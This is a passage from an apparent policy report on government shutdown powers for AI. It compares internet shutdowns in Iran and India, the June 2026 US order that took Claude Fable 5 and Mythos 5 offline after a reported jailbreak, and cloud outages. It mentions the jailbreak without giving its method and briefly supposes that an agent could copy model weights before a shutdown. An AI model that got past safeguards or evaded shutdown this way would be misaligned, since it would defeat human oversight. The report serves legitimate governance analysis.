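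The Indian rules also gave many people the power to shut down the internet, since each state's home secretary can order a shutdown alone within that state. Twelve states and territories used this power in 2025, more than five times each on average. The earlier calculations on quorums used a rate of one attempt a year to misuse an AI switch. That rate could be far too low for a power that dozens of officials hold separately.

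### How Iran made shutdowns easier to live with

Iran's government has rebuilt the national network so that it can cut people off from the world without stopping its own work. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) explains that for decades the country's traffic has passed through two gateways, one belonging to the state telecoms company TIC and the other to a research institute. The TIC gateway now carries most of that traffic. The state has also built a domestic system, the National Information Network, and has tried to push people onto it by making the global internet more expensive and harder to use.

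| Shutdown | Occasion | Length | What kept working |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Protests over fuel prices | Under 5 days | The domestic network, for most people |
| Autumn 2022 | Protests after Mahsa Amini's death in custody | About 100 hours, over two weeks of nights | Fixed lines |
| June 2025 | War with Israel | About 4 days | The domestic network and approved users |
| January 2026 | Protests over living costs | 17 to 20 days | Very little at first |
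| February to May 2026 | War with the United States and Israel | 88 days | The domestic network and approved users |

In 2019 Iran's internet providers mainly withdrew their routes, as Egypt's had done, though at different times. *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran*, by IODA, a Georgia Institute of Technology project that measures outages, calls this a "blunt force" method. In 2022 the government switched off only mobile networks, and only at night. That kept protesters offline when they were most likely to be on the streets, at less cost to businesses.

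By 2026 Iran was using a different method, silently discarding traffic at TIC's gateway while leaving most routes visible. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran*, compared routing records with daily scans of the whole internet and with their own test messages from five cities. In 2019 the share of Iranian address blocks with a visible route had fallen from 85 per cent to 55. During the 2026 shutdowns it stayed at 80 per cent or above, so monitoring routes alone would not have revealed the shutdowns. But in January the number of Iranian machines that the scans could find fell by 98 per cent. Separate operators lost their connections at almost the same time, which suggests one central control point.

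A gateway that discards traffic can still let selected traffic through. Iran's shutdown in January 2026 was apparently rushed, and even the domestic network and approved users' SIM cards went down, according to IODA. The approved users got their service back first. Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) describes the period from 18 January as a managed restoration with a list of permitted users and services. Meanwhile, the security forces had killed many protesters. Rosson and Anthonio report that a US-based rights group had confirmed more than 7,000 deaths by 12 February.

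The next shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. IODA's *From War to Sovereignty* (2026) explains that in April the government introduced "Internet Pro", which gave officials and authorised businesses unfiltered access while everyone else stayed on the domestic network. Approved accounts also kept posting on X. ASL19's *Internet Shutdown For The Many, Access For The Few* (2026) argues that this let them pose as the voice of the nation while other Iranians couldn't reply. Amjadi's *The Internet as a Tool of Wartime Governance in Iran* (2026), written in June, reports that the state had begun to restore access gradually after 88 days.

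The lengths in the table are consistent with the idea that a shutdown has to end soon if it also stops the government's own services, because it harms the government too, but can go on for months if it spares them. Five cases in one country can't prove this, and the longest shutdown came during a war, when the government would have had other reasons to keep going. Still, the pattern is worrying for anyone designing an AI switch. Being able to stop one model, customer or region protects bystanders, but it also lets whoever holds the switch avoid the disruption it causes.

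Users have tried to bypass the gateway, mainly through Starlink, a satellite internet service. The government has made unauthorised use a crime. On 30 September 2026 a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would lose the ability to cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026), which reports the remark, interprets it as an admission that shutdowns depend on infrastructure the state physically controls. Open-weight AI models could lead to a similar response. A government that can't reach the copies may target data centres or the power supply instead, and do much more damage.

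### What researchers have found about causes

Case studies of Egypt, India and Iran don't show how typical those countries are. In *Blocking the Bottleneck* (2018), Tina Freyburg and Lisa Garbe compared elections in sub-Saharan Africa from 2014 to 2016, using data they collected on who owned each country's internet providers. Shutdowns occurred in authoritarian countries and were more likely where the state owned most of the provider market. That makes sense, since a minister can instruct a state company, while a private one may object or at least ask for a written order.

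But the study covers only a few dozen elections, and few of them had shutdowns. Governments also choose whether to keep telecoms companies state-owned, and those that care most about control may be more likely to do so. So the finding shows where shutdowns are likely, but it doesn't show that selling the companies would prevent them. In Egypt, private ownership made little difference once the government ordered companies to cut off access.

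In *Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (2019), Jan Rydzak tested whether shutdowns calm unrest by matching daily records of shutdowns and protests across India's 36 states and territories in 2016. Violent protest tended to increase under a shutdown, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. Rydzak's explanation is that peaceful marches need communication and coordination that riots don't. But officials cut the internet when they expect violence, so some of the violence would have happened anyway. Daily data show what happened after each shutdown, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The study is therefore stronger evidence that shutdowns don't reliably restore order than that they cause riots.

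In *Pulling the Plug* (2015), Anita Gohdes compared the timing of internet shutdowns in Syria with daily counts of people killed by government forces between 2011 and 2013. Observers record fewer deaths when communications are down, which could make a shutdown look less deadly than it was. She therefore estimated the unrecorded deaths from the overlap between several separate lists of victims. Killings rose around the shutdowns, especially where the army was fighting rebels.

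In a later article, *Repression Technology* (2020), Gohdes classified more than 60,000 records of killings by whether the government had singled out the victim. A larger share of the killings were targeted where the internet worked than where access was poor, probably because the government could use the internet to find people. A repressive government can therefore gain from leaving the network on as well as from turning it off.

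Gohdes can't show that the shutdowns caused the killings, since the army may have planned an offensive and a shutdown together. But a joint plan would still be damning, because when judging who can be trusted with a switch, the holders' intentions matter more than whether the shutdown worked.

Shutdowns may also spread from country to country. For countries with no earlier shutdown in its data, the Internet Society calculated a 9.5 per cent chance of a first one in a given year if a neighbour had had one the year before, and about a 1 per cent chance otherwise. Imitation is only one possible reason, because neighbours often share wars, election calendars and unrest, and the analysis doesn't adjust for these.

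### What a shutdown costs

Most estimates of the economic cost of shutdowns adapt a method that Darrell West of the Brookings Institution used in 2016. The method multiplies the size of the economy by the share that depends on the internet and by the length of the shutdown. A country with an annual output of $365 billion produces $1 billion a day. If 4 per cent of that depends on the internet, a one-day nationwide shutdown costs $40 million, and one that covers a tenth of the country costs about $4 million. West estimated that 81 shutdowns in 19 countries over one year cost at least $2.4 billion.

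The method is easy to apply but gives only a rough idea of the scale of the losses. It assumes that everything the internet sector would have produced is lost, which makes the estimate too high because some customers only postpone their purchases. It also leaves out investors who stay away, firms that close for good and patients who can't call a doctor, which makes the estimate too low.

IODA cites an estimate by FactNameh, an Iranian fact-checking group, that the 2026 shutdown cost Iran about $40 million a day. Over 88 days that comes to about $3.5 billion. The government kept the internet shut down even though 10 million Iranians depend on the digital economy. Vodafone, which has had to carry out shutdown orders, reported in September 2026 that shutdowns are becoming more costly and often fail to achieve what governments want. As a mobile operator it loses money in every shutdown, so it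 has an interest in that conclusion, though Rydzak's results are consistent with it. High costs evidently don't deter a government that thinks its survival is at stake, especially if other people bear most of them.

### The American debate

The United States has also debated an internet "kill switch". In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper introduced the Protecting Cyberspace as a National Asset Act. The bill would have let the president declare a cyber emergency and order the operators of critical networks to take protective measures for 30 days at a time. Lieberman made it harder to defend when he told CNN that China could disconnect parts of its internet in a war and "we need to have that here too".

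The sponsors answered that their bill would narrow a cruder power the president already had under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. That section allows the government to close or take over any facility for wire communication if the president proclaims a war or the threat of one. A national emergency is enough for radio. Congress extended the section to wire communication in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, with telephones and telegraphs in mind. No court has decided how far the section covers the internet.

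Ted Lieu's office makes much the same argument for the AI Kill Switch Act, that officials have an awkward old power and would do better with a clear new one. That argument failed to persuade enough people in 2010. After Egypt's shutdown, the senators reintroduced their bill with a new clause saying that the president had no authority to shut down the internet. It didn't pass either, and the older, vaguer power in section 706 is still in force.

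Officials in the United States have a narrower power to request shutdowns of mobile service, and most of its rules are secret. After the London bombings of July 2005, officials in New York cut mobile service in tunnels into Manhattan without coordinating the decision, fearing that someone might set off a bomb by phone. The federal government and the phone companies then agreed on Standard Operating Procedure 303 (SOP 303). When officials request a shutdown, a centre in the Department of Homeland Security asks them a series of questions to check that it is necessary, then passes the request to the companies.

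The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued to see the procedure, including the questions. It won in 2013, but an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the government could withhold the text if releasing it might endanger someone's life. That is a real concern, because a bomber who knew the questions might imitate an official. But keeping the questions secret also prevents the public from judging how strict the test is.

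In August 2011, San Francisco's transit agency, BART, turned off mobile service in several underground stations for about three hours because it expected a protest over a police shooting. BART owned the equipment, so it needed nobody's permission. After a public outcry it adopted a stricter policy on shutdowns, and California later required a judge's order for most such cuts. Nothing on the scale of India's shutdowns followed. Access Now's 2025 count has only one American entry, TikTok's 14-hour outage in January under a law that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld.

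### How much of this applies to AI

The number of internet shutdowns is a poor guide to how often officials would abuse a shutdown control for AI. A government that cuts the internet during a protest usually wants to stop people talking to each other. Shutting down a company's AI model leaves phones, newspapers and the rest of the internet working, so it is much less useful to a government facing protests.

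Product safety is a closer comparison for an order against one dangerous AI model. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes, and did not let it fly again for 20 months. Regulators in democracies routinely halt the use or sale of aircraft, medicines and cars, and people rarely accuse them of doing so to hold on to power. Critics more often complain that regulators acted too late or listened too much to the manufacturer.

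The comparison with aircraft gets weaker as people come to rely on AI for reading the news, translating, writing and organising. A campaign that runs on one AI service would lose much of its ability to communicate if officials stopped that service the week before an election. Officials could cite only a security flaw as the reason, and few outsiders could check the claim. A broad order, such as one that closes data centres or stops all commercial models, resembles an internet shutdown more than a recall.

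Most of the shutdowns have happened where courts couldn't or wouldn't restrain the government. Myanmar is under military rule, and Iran's judges don't stop its security forces. Apart from India, the democracies in Access Now's count for 2025 have only a few entries each, and several of those are bans on a single platform. Supporters of the American or British proposals can reasonably say that the United States and Britain belong with these other democracies.

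Officials in India cut off whole districts over exams, even though the country had a statute, a list of authorised officials, a review committee and a judgment from its highest court. Panama, another democracy, cut off a province for nearly two weeks in 2025 during protests about pensions. York (2026), in *Digital Hopes, Real Power*, describes shutdowns in general as having gone from rare to routine.

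This drift towards lesser uses is the part of the record that applies best to AI, because it doesn't depend on officials wanting to silence anyone. It needs only a power that is quick to use, has few consequences for the official who uses it, and can be used on vague grounds. An AI switch could easily meet all three conditions. An official might first use it to stop a model that was attacking hospitals, and a few years later to stop one that students were using to cheat.

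Two things would make the drift slower for AI. The companies receiving the orders are rich, have good lawyers and lose money with every hour of a stop, while many telecoms operators depend on the government for their licences. Stopping a popular model would also annoy customers across the country at once, including many government supporters. India's shutdowns mostly hit a few districts at a time, where the people affected have less influence. But an AI switch that worked by region or by customer would let a government avoid annoying so many people at once, much as Iran's list of approved users did.

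In a country with strong courts, officials are therefore more likely to extend the use of an AI shutdown switch to ordinary problems than to cut off the opposition on election night. Where courts are weak, there is good reason to expect them to do both.

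## The US order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

In June 2026, a US order took a widely used AI model offline. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it, even though the United States has strong courts. It is the best evidence so far of how a government would use a central power to shut down AI.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations try to find flaws in their own software before attackers do.

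### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) explains that the Pentagon wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When the talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the models and labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it is contesting in court.

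Project Glasswing caused more distrust. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many overseas, but Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

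Within days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent.

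The next day officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes and no earlier warning of a national security threat. At 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring access by any foreign national. By 10 pm it had disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

### How a rule about foreigners stopped everyone

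Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department sends these letters to tell a company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new regulation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

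Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the government require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

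Export law also counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, unless that person is a permanent resident. Under the order, a Canadian engineer on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office needed a licence just as a user in Toronto did.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service can usually guess which country a user is in from their internet address, but it can't use that address to tell a French student in Chicago from an American one. Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties, so the company shut off both models for everyone. With a few weeks' notice, it might have kept them running for businesses that could verify their staff's nationality. Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

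The order's legality is doubtful, because using a model over the internet without receiving its weights may not be an export. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009 to 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote access to cloud software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power.

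Commerce could reply that access gives away some of the technology, because foreign companies can train their own models on a large number of Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument by comparing a model to an ordinary program. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version.

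Rozenshtein, a law professor, offers the government a better argument. An answer that helps someone build a tool for cyber-attacks might itself count as controlled technology. But that supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters fail to block such answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they do. Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible, but Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that it was "on very shaky legal ground". The department had a good claim to control the weights, but a much weaker one to control every conversation with the model.

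### Two accounts of one jailbreak

David Sacks gave the government's side in a post on X on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both sides had got past the guardrails separating the public model from the full hacking ability of Mythos. He said officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" when Amodei refused. Sacks found it inconsistent that Anthropic had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon but called this flaw minor.

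Other officials supported him, describing the order as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate, Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government also suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak, and nobody has published evidence for the suspicion.

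Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on 12 June, the day before Sacks's post. It said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws. It argued that recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" for this was disproportionate, and that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

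Anthropic later tested the claim that other models could do the same, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce that code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

That is strong evidence that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. It doesn't fully address the government's fear about what the model could do without its safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level, so a broader jailbreak of Fable would have mattered more than a jailbreak of one of those models. But officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could get past, and no developer knows how to build those. On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably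 right about the jailbreak, though the government had reason to worry about the model's capabilities.

Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. On 14 June, the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (Stamos et al., 2026) asked the government to lift the order. It argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, that spotting insecure code is a defensive skill, and that the order had taken the best tools away from the people who repair software. The letter had more than 80 signatures at first. SC Media later counted 126, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security.

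The security entrepreneur Zack Korman thought the letter contradicted itself. There is a tension, since losing a model can't hurt defenders much if other models do the job almost as well. Korman also noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Another critic, Davi Ottenheimer, opposed the order but complained that some signatories had earlier presented Mythos as a serious threat.

It is harder to judge whether the government was also punishing Anthropic. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, writing that each day proved the Pentagon was right to expel the company. Hegseth didn't sign the order, and the jailbreak was real. Still, the government had already blacklisted Anthropic, so it should expect people to doubt its motives for taking the company's best product off the market.

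### What Anthropic agreed to

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick. Their questions included whether Anthropic had seen the evidence, whether it had a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). One of the four, Ted Lieu, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

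On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". For four days the most powerful version was available to organisations the government had chosen, while the public version stayed offline.

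Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. It also described some specific steps:

- a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and also blocks more harmless coding requests
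- earlier government access to powerful new models and their safeguards
- staff and computing power for joint research with the government
- a common scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, for judging how serious a jailbreak is

The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If both sides had accepted such a scale in early June, they could have argued about a score instead of whether the jailbreak was "serious". According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged both the original and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's experts thought better of the original safeguards than its order implied.

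Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick can reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, whose exact terms remain undisclosed. The law firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is not neutral, but Lutnick's letter does reserve that right.

### Speed, precision, reasons and appeal

Anthropic disabled the models at most 4 hours and 39 minutes after receiving the letter, and about a day after Jassy's call. A government order can therefore take effect within hours if the developer obeys. Even so, an agent could have copied a one-terabyte model twice over a one-gigabit connection in those 4 hours and 39 minutes.

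Officials acted that quickly partly by cutting verification short. Anthropic, the government and Amazon spent the next two weeks examining the report together while the models were off. Shutting down a model before checking a report is reasonable if the check is quick, but here hundreds of millions of people waited 18 days for access to return.

The order was aimed at foreigners but also cut off Americans, including people defending American networks. An analysis published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, criticises the order for sorting people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. The order required a licence for a French hospital but not for an American criminal. It covered a fairly narrow set of models, however, so a hospital that used Fable 5 to check prescriptions could switch to Opus 4.8 if its staff had prepared for that.

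Lutnick cited the risk that foreign military intelligence might obtain the models, as the regulation requires, but not the facts behind it. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The public first heard the government's explanation from Sacks, an adviser who had not signed the order.

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. He also said that no other departments had formally reviewed it, because an "is informed" letter doesn't require that (S&P Global, 2026). The four members of Congress had asked whether the department consulted other agencies and notified the public, as they believe the 2018 act requires for such a control. No court has ruled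 on the point.

The options for appeal worked worst. Anthropic could apply for a licence through the department's ordinary website, but that meant asking the same department to reverse its decision. Customers could also sue. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. A shutdown of a few weeks can therefore cause harm and end before a judge rules on whether it was lawful, which leaves the legality of the next order just as uncertain.

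Only negotiation worked, and it favoured the government. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Fortune (2026) describes another shutdown as a risk to that sale. A company in that position has good reason to accept terms it might have successfully challenged in court.

The case shows that even strong courts may not rule before a shutdown ends. We can't tell from one case how often officials would misuse a shutdown power, or how much the quarrel with Anthropic influenced this one. Anthropic complied within hours, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a developer refused. The government feared what people might do with Fable 5, so the order also didn't test whether a shutdown would work against an AI system acting on its own.

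### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Three years earlier, at the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy the day the Garante announced the order. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding clearer privacy notices, an age check and a way to object to the use of personal data.

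| | Italy, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | Same day as the announcement | Under five hours from the letter |
| Who lost access | Users in Italy | Every user in the world |
| Reasons | Published | Legal grounds in a confidential letter, without the evidence |
| Way back | Published conditions, and a right to go to court | Negotiation, on terms not fully disclosed |
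| Length | Four weeks | 18 days |

OpenAI could limit the block to Italy because it could estimate where its users were, though some Italians got around it with VPNs. The Garante's power also covered only Italy, so the people who lost the service were mostly those it answers to.

A security agency has more reason to keep evidence secret than a privacy regulator does, since publishing the details of a jailbreak could help attackers. But that doesn't explain why Anthropic, which had to repair the flaw, at first received only verbal evidence.

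### Customers and governments abroad

People in much of the world learned in one evening how much they depended on an American company and the US government. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access to Fable 5. EGDF, which represents European game developers, said that studios had to adapt overnight and that small ones lacked the backups that large groups had.

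Some companies may not have known they used the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned customers to check sales platforms and coding tools that might call the model indirectly or adopt the newest one automatically. Contracts were also poorly suited to an 18-day stop. Spencer Fane points out that they typically offer credits for a brief outage and a right to end the contract after a long one, and 18 days falls between the two.

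The European Commission said that measures like the US order "should not be discriminatory against partners", according to *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Britain and the EU sought exemptions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) cites reports that Washington would not grant the British request. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that if others control infrastructure, they can unplug it.

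This dependence extends well beyond one model. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites official figures showing that the EU relies on outsiders for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing. The United States and China together control about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure. The United States can therefore easily exploit the chokepoints that Farrell and Newman describe by issuing an order, whether or not Lutnick intended to pressure allies.

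### The search for alternatives

The order gave new force to existing plans for "sovereign AI", meaning models, chips and data that a country controls itself. The European Commission had published its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June, nine days before the letter. The package is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Under its proposed rules, only about 10 per cent of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong European standard.

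The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes a split between researchers who want a large joint investment in European models and others who think Europe can't catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. The German MEP Sergey Lagodinsky suggested pooling computing power with countries such as Canada and Singapore. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, would focus on smaller models that need less power and fewer chips. Her suggestion is the quickest to carry out and would be enough for many uses, though probably not for matching Mythos at cyber-defence.

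In July the Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, which aims to make access to advanced models more reliable and improve the capacity to evaluate them. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* also cites decisions by French and German intelligence agencies to replace the American data company Palantir. France's agency announced its switch to a French supplier, ChapsVision, in June. Agencies rarely plan a change of that size in three weeks, so the order may have done more to confirm the decision than to cause it.

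People in India proposed a public fund of 500 billion rupees a year, about $5 billion, and urged companies to use open and Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s model shutdown just handed India’s sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. The fund is only a proposal, but Chinese open-weight models already exist, and the German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best of them do most of what Fable 5 does. Hospitals and companies that download these models are safer from future American shutdown orders, but this also makes the models harder to shut down when there is good reason to.

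American developers responded by giving the government more say before release. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't quite what the company considered optimal (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show powerful models to officials up to 30 days before release, and explicitly disclaimed any compulsory licence. When a congressman asked in July how the government could make the next developer take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal".

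## What happens when a central control point fails or is hijacked

Anthropic took Fable 5 offline in June because an official ordered it to. An engineer's mistake, faulty software or an intruder can also cause a control point to stop a system when nobody in authority wants it stopped. Companies that run other large central controls have had all three problems, and many have published detailed accounts.

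### A bad update on eight million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software that organisations install on their computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 it sent out an update meant to detect new kinds of attack, and Windows computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update required the software to compare 21 pieces of information, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing one, it accessed memory it should not have, which crashed Windows. Earlier updates had the same mismatch but caused no crashes because they accepted any value in the 21st place. The program that checked updates before release also assumed there would be 21, so it did not catch the mismatch.

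CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed more than eight million devices, or over 100,000 a minute, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Technicians had to repair many of the computers by hand, and it took ten days to get about 99 per cent of the devices back online. CrowdStrike intended these updates to counter new threats quickly and did not release them in stages. If it had sent this one to 1 per cent of customers first and waited, about 80,000 computers would have crashed.

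Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, had a similar accident on 18 November 2025. Cloudflare (2025) traces it to a change in database permissions, which put duplicate entries into a file used to recognise automated visitors. The file doubled in size, and Cloudflare's systems copied it to the whole network within minutes. It was too big for the software that read it, and websites showed error pages for about three hours. At first the database produced good and bad files in turn, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's machines, happened to go down too.

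Both faults spread through a channel the company had built for speed. An AI shutdown command needs a similar channel, so a mistaken command would also reach every machine quickly. The mistake can be small. In another Cloudflare accident, in February 2026, a clean-up job that should have removed unused internet addresses read an empty value as an instruction to remove all of them. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of those that customers had brought to the service, before engineers stopped it (Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*). Similarly, an AI shutdown command with the model's name left blank could shut down every model, unless the software rejects incomplete commands.

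### Losing the tools for repair

On 4 October 2021, a Facebook engineer doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the network that connects the company's data centres. The command instead disconnected all of them. Facebook (2021) explains that an audit tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

Facebook's DNS servers then withdrew their own routes. Each server was programmed to do this if it lost contact with the data centres, which is sensible when one server has a bad connection and others can take over. This time they all lost contact and withdrew at once, so nobody could reach Facebook.

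The same failure cut engineers off from their normal remote access and their emergency network, and without DNS many of their diagnostic tools stopped working. Staff had to travel to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The outage lasted about six hours. Facebook still thought the security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident.

An AI developer that runs its shutdown control over the same network as its models could end up worse off, unable either to stop a dangerous model or to restart a safe one. The control therefore needs its own network and logins, and someone on site who can use it. Johnny Young, a security expert formerly at IBM, said in Communications of the ACM that if Facebook's account was accurate, a hacker who got in could have taken down the whole global network with "a single router command".

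### Why recovery takes longer than the repair

The October 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) began when two copies of a program that updated a database's DNS record conflicted. AWS ran several copies so that one could fail safely. One copy was running unusually slowly and replaced a new list of addresses with an old one. The other, which was deleting old lists, then deleted that one and left the record empty. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that engineers restored the record in 2 hours and 37 minutes, but other services had problems for almost 12 more hours.

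Much of the delay came from leases, which resemble the expiring chip licences that some researchers propose for AI. AWS's servers hold leases that a management system has to keep renewing, and that system depended on the database. When the leases ran out, programs already running carried on, but the servers couldn't accept new ones. Once the database returned, so many servers needed leases that their requests timed out before the system could process them, then went back into the queue. AWS had no procedure for this, and its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

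A licensing scheme for AI chips could get stuck in the same way. Suppose a million chips have one-hour licences, and the server needs a thousandth of a second to renew a current licence but a hundredth of a second to replace an expired one. Normally the server is busy for 17 minutes in every hour. If all the licences expire, replacing them takes 2 hours and 47 minutes, so the first chips to recover would lose their licences again while others were still waiting. The server could prevent this by processing renewals first.

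Microsoft had a longer outage on 12 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden defect made the servers that direct traffic to its email service freeze under heavy load. The load was heavy because maintenance had left fewer servers running, Microsoft had just moved traffic from its Teams service onto them, and North America was at its busiest. When some servers froze, an automatic system sent their traffic to the others, which then froze too. Email traffic fell by 84 per cent within an hour, according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*. Users' devices kept trying to reconnect, which threatened to overwhelm each server as it came back.

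Spare capacity can run out when failures coincide with maintenance. If 100 servers are each 70 per cent busy, they are doing the work of 70 fully busy servers. If maintenance removes 14, the other 86 are 81 per cent busy, which is still safe. If 17 of those then freeze, the remaining 69 have more work than they can do, and each further failure adds to the load on the rest.

| Outage | What spread the fault | What slowed recovery | Length |
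|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2021 | One command, then automatic withdrawal of routes | Engineers lost remote access | About 6 hours |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | An update sent to all customers at once | Repairs by hand | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, 10 days for most repairs |
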